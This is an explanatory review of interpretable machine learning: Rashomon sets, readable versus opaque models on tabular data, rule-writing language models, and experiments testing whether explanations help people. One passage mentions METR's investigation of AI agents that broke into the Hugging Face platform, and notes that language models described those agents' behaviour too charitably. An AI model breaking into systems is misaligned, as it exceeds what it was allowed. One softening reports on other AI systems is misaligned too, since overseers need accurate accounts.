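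Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set exactly. First choose a class of models, such as all trees up to a certain depth, and a tolerance θ. A model f belongs to the Rashomon set if

training error of f ≤ lowest training error in the class + θ.

If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and the tolerance θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with an error of at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to this set.

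An accurate model is more likely to be simple if many varied models predict well than if only a handful do. Even a huge set of accurate models might not include a simple one, because it could consist entirely of large networks that differ in small details. Semenova and colleagues therefore assume, roughly, that models from the simple class can closely approximate models from the complex one. Under that assumption, they prove that the simple class contains a model about as accurate as the best complex one. The assumption may not hold for a particular dataset, and Rudin's own wording is cautious ("probably", "I suspect").

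The set is hard to measure directly, but it is probably large if several standard algorithms perform about equally well. Many different models must then fit the data, and a search for a readable one is likely to succeed. Semenova and colleagues also studied what happens as the class grows, for example by allowing deeper trees. In all 52 datasets they examined, the lowest training error first fell and then levelled off, after which further complexity only made good models a smaller share of the class. The point where the error levelled off was often a good place to stop adding complexity. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) computes Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets and likewise argues that good models make up a larger share of simpler classes.

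The same abundance is a problem for anyone who wants reasons from a model. Suppose the bank's data support two short lists with the same error rate, one relying on income and the other on savings. The first refuses an applicant with a low income and good savings, and the second accepts them. If the bank uses the first, "your income is too low" accurately describes its model, but the bank had no better evidence for that model than for the one that would have granted the loan.

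Rudin acknowledges that a small change in the data or the algorithm may produce a completely different model, and sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. That helps the people who build the model more than the people it classifies. A partial remedy is to examine all the good models before choosing one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every list in the Rashomon set, so the bank could at least discover how many of its applicants would get a different answer from an equally good list. An opaque network is also one of many good models, so switching to one would not solve the problem and would make it harder to notice.

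### What does readability cost on tables of data?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, published a well-known chart showing accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on any data. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

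Rudin limits the claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or income. With such data, reading a model can even improve accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, while interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought significant gains. The 2021 survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* agrees that complex models are not always better, but expects them to be when the true pattern is complicated and there is enough varied data to learn it.

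In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, in 68,500 runs altogether. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data, which supports Rudin's claim.

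*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a later version of the additive model from the pneumonia study, with two popular opaque methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, which add up the outputs of many small trees. On 24 real datasets, the average AUC was 0.9094 for LightGBM, 0.9080 for the EBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost. Differences this small would rarely matter, so on this evidence a readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one. But an EBM can have dozens of graphs, and the paper's own more compact models scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points lower than these three on average across all 40 of its datasets.

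Those comparisons leave out the strongest opaque competitor, the tabular foundation model. This is a large neural network trained on a vast number of datasets, many of them synthetic. The user gives it a full set of labelled cases and a new case, and it immediately predicts the new case's label without training on that set. Eisenberg and colleagues tested two of these models against older methods in 386 evaluations drawn from four collections of datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for some of the models, with the number of datasets in brackets.

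| Model | CC-18 (69) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque foundation model) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost (opaque, many small trees) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ (linear final step) | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| EBM (additive) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The EBM is close to CatBoost on three of the four collections and two points behind on the other. It trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, which probably favours foundation models because they are especially good with little data, but many medical datasets are no bigger than that. Rudin's claim therefore holds up well against the opaque models of 2018, but a hospital that chooses an additive model today may be giving up a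 few correct answers in every hundred.

TICL³, the model that Eisenberg and colleagues propose, recovers much of the lost accuracy by using a foundation model. It first fits one linear model to the whole table. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find up to 400 similar training cases and fits a linear correction to them. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models, so a reader can see exactly how much each feature contributed to the score. Across all 386 evaluations, TICL³ was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2.

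The contributions in TICL³ accurately describe the model's last step, but they do not show how a feature influenced the choice of similar cases. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with zero weight may still have affected the outcome through that choice. If the bank refused an applicant, the staff could report the weights but could not say why the network had compared her with those 400 people.

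Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, explain predictions through past cases instead of model weights. Their KernelICL predicts with a weighted average of the training labels, so a doctor can look up the earlier patients who counted most, though here too an opaque network determines which patients count as similar. They report performance on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues compared two versions of KernelICL with the newer TabICLv2 and found that KernelICL trailed by 0.5 to 4.7 points, depending on the collection of datasets.

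A third approach extracts rules from the foundation model and then uses them without the model. Karabulut, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules*, query the model with partial descriptions of a case, such as a hepatitis patient who takes antivirals and feels generally unwell. If the model gives survival a probability of 0.92 and the threshold is 0.8, the program records the rule "antivirals and malaise, therefore survival". They found that readable classifiers built from such rules predicted at least as well as those built from conventionally mined rules, including on tables of only about 100 rows.

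### Can language models write the rules?

In October 2026 Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, tried a more direct method. Their program, CLIPPER, asks a language model to write a classifier one rule at a time. In each round it does the following:

1. It draws up to 100 labelled training cases, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly.
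2. It asks the language model for one rule, written as a short piece of Python code.
3. It tests the rule on all the training cases, and either keeps it with a weight that reflects how well it did or rejects it.
4. It gives more importance to the cases that are still wrong, and starts again.

The finished classifier adds up the weights of the rules that apply to a case. It runs without the language model, so the language model's internal process for writing a rule has no effect on later predictions. The median number of rules per classifier ranged from 4.5 to 13.5, depending on the settings.

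Kumar and colleagues first ran 12 existing readable methods on eight tables from the Kruschel collection, including the COMPAS data, in 4,510 experiments. SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999, did best, and CORELS came second. CLIPPER works the same way as SLIPPER, except that a language model writes the rules. With both programs limited to samples of 100 cases and 1,200 training cases in total, CLIPPER had an average error of 22.5% and SLIPPER 23.4%. Once CLIPPER also received simple statistics about the full training data, it beat CORELS at every size tested. Only SLIPPER with unrestricted access to the data did better than this version of CLIPPER, and only with 2,000 training cases.

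Part of the gain seems to come from the language model's existing knowledge of the world. When Kumar and colleagues replaced feature names such as "age" and "income" with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Knowledge that asthma is dangerous might have stopped a language model from writing the asthma rule in the pneumonia case, but a common prejudice about who repays loans could enter a classifier in the same way. People have some chance of catching such a prejudice because they can read the rules.

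CLIPPER makes readable models cheaper to build, at about four cents per classifier with a small language model. Kumar and colleagues compare it with other readable methods but not with a foundation model or boosted trees, so their work does not establish how much accuracy readable models lose.

### Images and free text

Rules and additive graphs need features that mean something on their own, which individual pixels do not. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes building some readability into the network. One design learns prototypes, which are typical parts of each kind of bird, from training photographs. It compares parts of the bird in a new picture with these prototypes and adds up the similarities. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers each resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. According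 to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. The network uses these comparisons to classify the bird, rather than producing them afterwards as an explanation. But it also learns what counts as similar, so a viewer who sees two heads side by side cannot tell whether the network matched them on colour, shape or the blur in the background.

Text lies in between, since words have meanings but a classifier often needs the whole sentence. A rule that looks for "terrible" will misclassify "not terrible at all". Kumar and colleagues found that language models help a great deal. On five sets of messages and reviews, with 750 training examples, CLIPPER had an average error of 16.4% and SLIPPER 26.0%, with both limited to rules about which words appear. CLIPPER can also write regular expressions, which are search patterns for strings of characters.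 These catch more than single words do, but long ones are hard to read, even for programmers.

People already accept that limitation for some uses. Kumar and colleagues mention METR's August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that had broken into the Hugging Face platform. METR, an AI evaluation group, had to sort a large number of the agents' messages. Its investigators had noticed that language models tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably, so instead of asking a model to label each message, they used AI agents to help write simple search patterns that anyone could inspect and that would treat every message in the same way.

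## How should a claim that a model is interpretable be tested?

The comparisons in the last section measured accuracy on held-back cases, but they mostly assumed that a model was readable because of its form, such as a rule list. Doshi-Velez and Kim objected to this habit in their 2017 paper, which also circulated as *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*. They observed that two groups of researchers relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". One group inferred that a system must be somehow interpretable because it was useful in an application. The other declared a class of models interpretable and then wrote algorithms to find the best model in that class.

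Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that rule lists look understandable to people and that people are the right judges, but they argue that intuition cannot settle comparisons. Suppose one loan model uses only three of forty features, while another compares each applicant with three typical past applicants, or prototypes. Both models are sparse, but each prototype has forty features of its own, so you can't tell by counting which model a loan officer would follow more easily. Intuition also cannot settle whether all rule lists are equally interpretable, or whether a doctor at a bedside needs the same kind of explanation as a geneticist who has a month to spare.

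Doshi-Velez and Kim's roadmap mixes definitions, hypotheses and advice. The three levels of testing are definitions, so they can be useful or useless but not false. The factors that might make tasks or methods similar are hypotheses, which they label as such and did not test. The rule that evidence should match the claim is advice to researchers.

### Three levels of testing

An application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who would use it, as they do the task it is meant to help with. At the bank, loan officers would review real applications, some with only the network's output and some with an explanation as well. The bank would count how many of the network's known mistakes the officers caught in each condition. If full reviews take too long, Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shorter or partial version of the task, as long as the participants are experts.

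They also want a comparison with explanations that people write. An experienced colleague could add a note to each application, and the bank could measure how much those notes helped. One study they hold up as an example includes such a baseline, although it concerns homework problems, not classifiers. In *AXIS*, Williams, Kim and colleagues (2016) collected explanations that learners wrote while solving problems, and used machine learning to choose which one to show the next learner. Learners who saw these explanations learned more than those given only the answers. Williams and colleagues also made a much harder comparison, with explanations by an experienced instructor, and found no difference in benefit.

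This level gives the strongest evidence, but only about one job, and it takes experts' time. It is also easy to get wrong. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes a test with fraud analysts who accepted or declined an online retailer's payments when a deployed model was unsure about them. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) built on that study but removed some of its simplifications to better match the analysts' actual work. The second study reached drastically different conclusions and found no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods added any benefit.

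A human-grounded evaluation still tests people but simplifies the task so that non-experts can do it. The bank might pay strangers online to read the rule list and answer questions about invented applicants. This is far cheaper. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, paid 200 people £3 each, £600 in total, to take part in a test of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure, because the experimenter can hold everything else constant. It also suits cases where experts are hard to reach. It can show that people understand one form of explanation better than another, but not that the better-understood form would help loan officers catch more mistakes.

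In a functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher chooses and computes a proxy measure without involving other people. One such proxy is the penalty on the number of rules in CORELS. Another is the depth of a decision tree, an example in the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. The chapter adds that the tree should still predict well. Otherwise, a tree with a single leaf would score best, even though it makes the same prediction for every case.

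A computer can often do this in seconds, and the result may be quite precise, such as that one algorithm finds shorter lists than another at the same accuracy. Showing that shorter lists are easier to understand requires other evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the proxy. They also accept it when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. Chen, Li and colleagues place tests of faithfulness at this level too. They warn that researchers often confuse these with tests of usefulness, but an explanation can describe a model perfectly without helping the person reading it.

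### What should the volunteers do?

Volunteers who test explanations outside a real application still need a task that can be scored. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest forced choice, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. Ideally, the score should depend only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether it is a readable model or a post hoc account, and regardless of whether the model's prediction was correct.

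In a forced choice, a participant sees two explanations and picks the better one. Suppose the bank has refused an applicant with no missed payments, an income of 20,000 and savings of 4,000. One explanation is the path through the rule list (income below 30,000, savings below 10,000). The other is a bar chart that gives income 70% of the weight. If 80 of 100 participants pick the path, the bank knows which explanation people prefer, but not whether they understood it. Participants could also prefer a false explanation because it is fluent. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, also object that some studies ask which explanation is "better" without saying what the explanation is for.

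In forward simulation, the participant gets an explanation and an input, and predicts the model's output. For example, the explanation could be the bank's rule list, and the input an applicant with one missed payment, an income of 24,000 and savings of 12,000. The right answer is "grant", by line 3. A cautious participant might answer "refuse" because of the missed payment. That answer would be wrong even if the applicant later defaulted, because the task is to predict the model's output. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, scores its participants this way. Someone who correctly identifies the bird but doesn't predict that the model will misclassify it gets no credit for simulation.

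In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and works out what change to the input would make the model give a different one. The bank has refused someone with three missed payments, an income of 20,000 and savings of 50,000. The right answer is fewer than two missed payments. A participant who ignores the order of the lines might suggest raising the income to 30,000, which would not change the output because line 1 has already decided the case. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses a variant that is easier to run on a large scale, in which the experimenter edits the input and the participant predicts the new output. For example, a participant asked whether the bank would lend to this person if the income were 35,000 should say no, because the three missed payments still decide the case.

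Hase and Bansal also found that the original form of forward simulation is flawed because many post hoc explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees "refuse: 92%" can predict a refusal without understanding the model. They therefore explained some cases and tested people on others. They measured how well participants could predict the model before seeing any explanations, and balanced cases that the model got right against cases that it got wrong, so that knowing the true answer would not be enough to predict the model's output. They also required an answer for every case, because some explanations apply only to a few.

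With these precautions, most of the benefit of explanations disappeared. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on film reviews and on a table of people's incomes, with 32 trained undergraduates who gave more than 2,100 answers. On the income table, participants predicted the model correctly about 71% of the time before seeing explanations, and LIME raised their accuracy by about 11 points. A method based on prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by nearly 10 points. No other method produced a clear gain. Of the paper's twenty such comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone, so even these two gains need repeating. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not seem to predict how much the explanations helped them in the counterfactual test, which is a good reason not to rely on forced choice alone.

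Good predictions do not prove understanding either. Baer and colleagues showed people curves with highlighted regions and asked which of two classes an AI would choose. There was no AI; the experimenters had decided that a peak in the relevant region meant one class and a valley the other. They therefore knew the right explanation exactly, which is impossible with a real model. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted another 20 without it. With perfectly placed highlights, they averaged 69% correct, against 50% for guessing. Only 14 of those 51 participants could name the peaks or valleys afterwards, and 31 named something else, such as the overall trend. Across the whole experiment, some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern. Similarly, someone could predict most of the bank's refusals from missed payments alone without knowing that savings matter.

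Researchers have started to replace the volunteers with language models, which is cheaper still. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the scores can be misleading. They chose cases half of which the classifier got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. A language model given only the task description and class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so it must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without seeing any examples or explanations. Adding explanations usually improved the score only slightly. Replacing the class names with labels like "Class 1" did not solve the problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then simply revealed which class each label stood for.

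Software can still help with these tests. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether people and language-model judges predict a model's behavior better after seeing its explanations. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a program on the same information a participant would see and check whether it can learn to answer the question the participant would be asked. If it can't, the explanation probably lacks the information people would need, and researchers can drop it before paying for a study. If the program succeeds, that is much weaker evidence that the explanation would help people, because the program may use patterns that no person would notice.

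### Connecting the cheap tests to the expensive ones

Doshi-Velez and Kim want the levels to inform each other. They ask which proxy measures suit which applications, what a simplified task must preserve from the real one, and what a proxy must capture about an explanation to predict how well people perform when using that explanation.

Baer and colleagues tested whether one proxy, faithfulness, tracks how well people predict when given an explanation. They measured faithfulness as the overlap between the highlights and the true region, and shifted the highlights to give overlaps of 100%, 85%, 70% and 55%, each shown to a separate group of participants. Participants predicted correctly 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time, respectively. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but not meaningfully different between 70% and 55%. The results were inconclusive on whether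 85% was worse than 100%. Raising a faithfulness score from 55% to 70% may therefore make no difference that a reader would notice, at least for explanations of this type.

Testing links one at a time is slow, and Doshi-Velez and Kim propose something more ambitious. Imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well people did the task with that method. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. Matrix factorisation, a technique that recommender systems use to guess which films a viewer will like, could then search the table for hidden dimensions. It assigns a few numbers to every task and every method, chosen so that

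performance ≈ (task's first number × method's first number) + (task's second number × method's second number) + …

Here is an invented table for the bank. Each cell gives the number of extra mistakes staff catch per hundred cases, and the brackets contain the numbers from the factorisation.

| Task | Feature weights for one case (3, 0) | Rule list (2, 3) | Similar past cases (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
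| Answering a customer's appeal (4, 1) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Checking the lending policy for bias (1, 5) | 3 | 17 | 7 |

The bank then adds a third task, approving urgent loans, and tests only two methods on it. Feature weights score 12 and the rule list scores 8. The task's numbers must therefore be 4 and 0, because 3 × 4 = 12 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 0 = 8. The bank can now predict a score of 2 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 8 for similar past cases without running the experiment.

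The factorisation produces only numbers, so somebody has to guess what they stand for. In this example, the first number seems to reflect a need to understand single decisions, and the second a need for an overview. The numbers are also not unique, because doubling the first number of every task and halving the first number of every method leaves the table unchanged. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect researchers to guess why certain tasks share a dimension, check the guess, and start again if it fails.

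The greater difficulty is filling the table, because each cell needs its own application-grounded experiment. Twenty tasks and ten methods make 200 cells, and if each cell took thirty experts two hours apiece, the table would require 12,000 expert hours. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest creating public repositories of real problems and linking them to experts who have agreed to work as paid evaluators. In one such problem, the system must help a lawyer look for discrimination in loan cases. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) calls the factorisation an interesting hypothesis but proposes instead to find out first what a task requires, and then design an algorithm to suit it.

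### What might make two tasks or two methods alike?

Doshi-Velez and Kim also guess that the hidden dimensions of tasks include scope and the time available. A customer who appeals against a refusal needs the reasons for that decision (a local explanation), while someone checking for bias needs the model's general patterns (a global one). Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that preventing errors at a hospital bedside may resemble spotting abusive posts on social media, because both require a quick judgement about a single case, whereas a scientist with a large genetic dataset may have days.

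They also expect needs to vary with where the incompleteness lies, such as in the inputs or the costs, and with how severe it is. For a self-driving car, one person may be merely curious about how it decides, another may want to check that it drives safely in cities, and a third may have an exact list of situations to test. The remaining task factor is the user's expertise. A clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions and so have one item to think about where a layperson has two. Experts may even prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they know.

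The factors for methods concern cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation that a reader handles as one item:

- the form of the chunks, which may be raw features, derived features such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases, or prototypes
- their number, and whether a prototype should count the same as a feature when it contains so much more information
- composition, meaning whether the explanation builds new units out of smaller ones (the bank could define a "reliable payer" once and use the term in later rules)
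- interactions, such as whether the chunks simply add up, and whether more of something always pushes the output in the same direction
- uncertainty, which covers how well people understand probabilities and random behaviour

Experimenters can cheaply isolate any of these factors in a simplified task. For example, two groups of volunteers could use the same rule list, one with ten seconds per applicant and the other with no limit. This only works if the simplified task keeps whatever matters in the real one. In 2022, Liao and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, still called it an open question whether simplified tasks do this. In their example, a person making decisions with an AI's help needs to know when the AI is unsure, but an ordinary simulation test does not measure whether an explanation conveys that.

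In the same paper, Liao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of the big table, using opinions instead of performance. They asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with investments how important twelve qualities of an explanation were for various uses. Covering everything the AI takes into account scored 4.28 out of 5 for auditing a model but only 3.34 for help with a decision, which fits the hypothesis about scope. The experts' ratings varied with the use, but not detectably with the AI's field (loans, hiring, investment, medicine or crime). That fits the idea that very different fields can share the same needs, although with about seven experts per field, the survey could easily have missed a difference.

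Brevity ranked ninth of twelve among the experts and last among the investors, which casts doubt on counting rules as a measure of interpretability. But people may not know what helps them, as the ratings in Hase and Bansal's experiment suggest, so the rankings justify testing this measure but not yet abandoning it.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main advice is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". If a contribution concerns a particular application, researchers should test it there, or at least with people on a closely related task. If it concerns a better algorithm for a class of models whose interpretability is already defined, a proxy measure is the right evidence. Angelino and colleagues' claim that CORELS lists are optimal follows this rule.

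Suppose researchers claim in an abstract that their new algorithm "helps loan officers catch wrongful refusals", but they haven't tested it with any loan officers. They have only found that, on ten datasets, its lists average four rules and an older algorithm's average nine, with equal accuracy. This evidence supports a narrower claim, that the algorithm "finds shorter lists at equal accuracy". If they paid volunteers to do forward simulation with both kinds of list and the results were good, they could also claim that people apply the shorter ones more accurately. To keep the original claim, they would need to test the algorithm with loan officers, or at least with people doing something very close to a loan officer's review.

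The paper would also have trouble reporting the four things that Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for: how the problem is incomplete, the level of evaluation, the relevant task factors, and the relevant method factors. It would have to state that officers cannot list every bad reason for a refusal in advance, that they judge single cases in a few minutes, and that the explanation consists of four rules about raw features. It would also have to give the level of evaluation as "proxy", and a reviewer could see at once that this does not match the officers' task.

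The reporting scheme needs a shared vocabulary, which was slow to develop. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Doshi-Velez's group, found that researchers still used the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. *Position* (2026) makes the related complaint that nobody can meaningfully assess an explanation's quality until its authors state what properties it should have and what it is for.

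Authors can satisfy the matching rule by claiming less. If every paper claimed only to produce shorter lists, the whole field could follow the rule and still not know whether short lists help anybody. Doshi-Velez and Kim partly address this problem by asking for proxies already validated with people, but they don't say who should do the validation or how close a proxy must come to real performance before others can rely on it.

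## Do the cheaper tests predict what happens in real use?

Most researchers in the field do not test their methods on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a database of academic publications. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained "XAI" (explainable AI) or a word like "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". They then narrowed these to the 253 that also contained a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those papers and found that 128 had tested a method on people, which is 0.7% of the original total.

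The true share must be higher, because the second search did not include "user study" or "participants", which are common in abstracts that describe experiments. For example, the abstract of *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions "user studies" but none of the required phrases, so the search would have missed an experiment with more than 1,600 recruits. Suh and colleagues also left out workshop papers. They argue that even if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would still be only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found a share of one in five. Even at that rate, most methods would be untested on their users, and some of the tests were poor. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether the method was explainable.

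Many researchers compute a measure of an explanation's quality instead of testing it with people. In *Unifying VXAI* (short for the evaluation of explainable AI), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduced or used such measures, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Some measure how short an explanation is, others how faithful it is to the classifier or how much it changes when the input changes slightly. They still call tests with people the gold standard for judging whether an explanation helps anyone. They also warn that faithfulness and plausibility do not necessarily go together. People are poor judges of faithfulness because, when a heatmap highlights something odd, they cannot tell whether the classifier or the explanation method is at fault.

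### Four experiments with apartment prices

If simplified tests predict real use, a model that people can easily simulate should also help them make good decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The participants, all laypeople, estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size, maintenance fee and number of bathrooms.

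In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four each had a model that used either two features or all eight and was either clear, with its formula on the screen, or a black box. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Both models made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

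After ten practice apartments, each participant priced twelve new ones. They first guessed what the model would predict, a task called forward simulation. Then they saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The distance between that estimate and the model's prediction showed how closely they followed the model.

The last two apartments were trick cases. The researchers invented one of them, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they would plausibly be worth in such a small home.

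As expected, people with the clear two-feature model were the best at simulating their model. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. The model alone was more accurate than the people using it, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box. The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where people without a model made the most accurate estimates. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, had similar results.

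Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a transparent model might make errors harder to notice. The first is that a screen full of coefficients may draw attention away from the apartment's odd layout. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. Someone who simulates the model well writes down its inflated price and then adjusts from there. People with a black box seemed to assume it would allow for the odd layout, so they wrote down a lower price and started from that.

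In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew that there was a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, even when the researchers labelled the black box a "human expert". This time, people with a clear model corrected its mistakes on the trap apartments as well as everyone else did. They had estimated each price before seeing the model's formula, and they started from that estimate.

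The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the simulation question, so participants had no simulated price to anchor on. Those with a clear model were still worse at correcting the traps, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and among them the difference between the clear model and the black box essentially disappeared. This fits the idea that the formula had distracted people. But the warning also told them to take the layout into account, which could have helped someone who had noticed the layout and trusted the formula anyway.

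The researchers designed the traps by reading the model's formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. So the formula helped people who inspected the model in advance, but not people who were pricing one apartment at a time. In the pneumonia project, researchers also found the asthma rule by reading a model, before any doctor had used it on a patient.

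### Predicting the AI or making the decision

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, compared forward simulation directly with the decision task it stands in for. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answer with either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

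In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people answered the question themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations. Each person who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| Result | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
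| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The simulation scores did not predict that people would catch more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. Preferences did not predict this either, because people making the decision preferred the explanation with which they made more mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

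They suspect the difference comes from effort. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but when judging a meal they can simply accept its advice. In a small follow-up, eleven people talked through their thoughts while making the real decision, and eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the simulation test. Talking may have made them study explanations they would otherwise have skipped, but eleven people are too few to establish this.

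Explanations improved decisions in this experiment. People answered correctly 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with the AI's advice alone and 46% without any AI. But the two comparison groups had only 19 and 18 people, and anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Bansal and colleagues noticed the same pattern in earlier studies that reported that explanations improved decisions. The AI would have done even better alone. In the apartment experiments, for instance, they give the average error as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, a persuasive explanation improves the results simply by making the person accept the AI's answer more often, so such a study cannot show that explanations help people recognise mistakes.

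One study used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted were right 88% of the time.

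Explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence on any of the three tasks, even when one of the researchers had prepared them by hand. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's recommendation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people corrected the AI's mistakes slightly more often with the explanation, possibly because most of those mistakes were obvious to a human reader.

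Explanations also made no significant difference in a much larger body of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, expressing each effect in standard deviations so that prices, diagnoses and test scores could be compared on one scale. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

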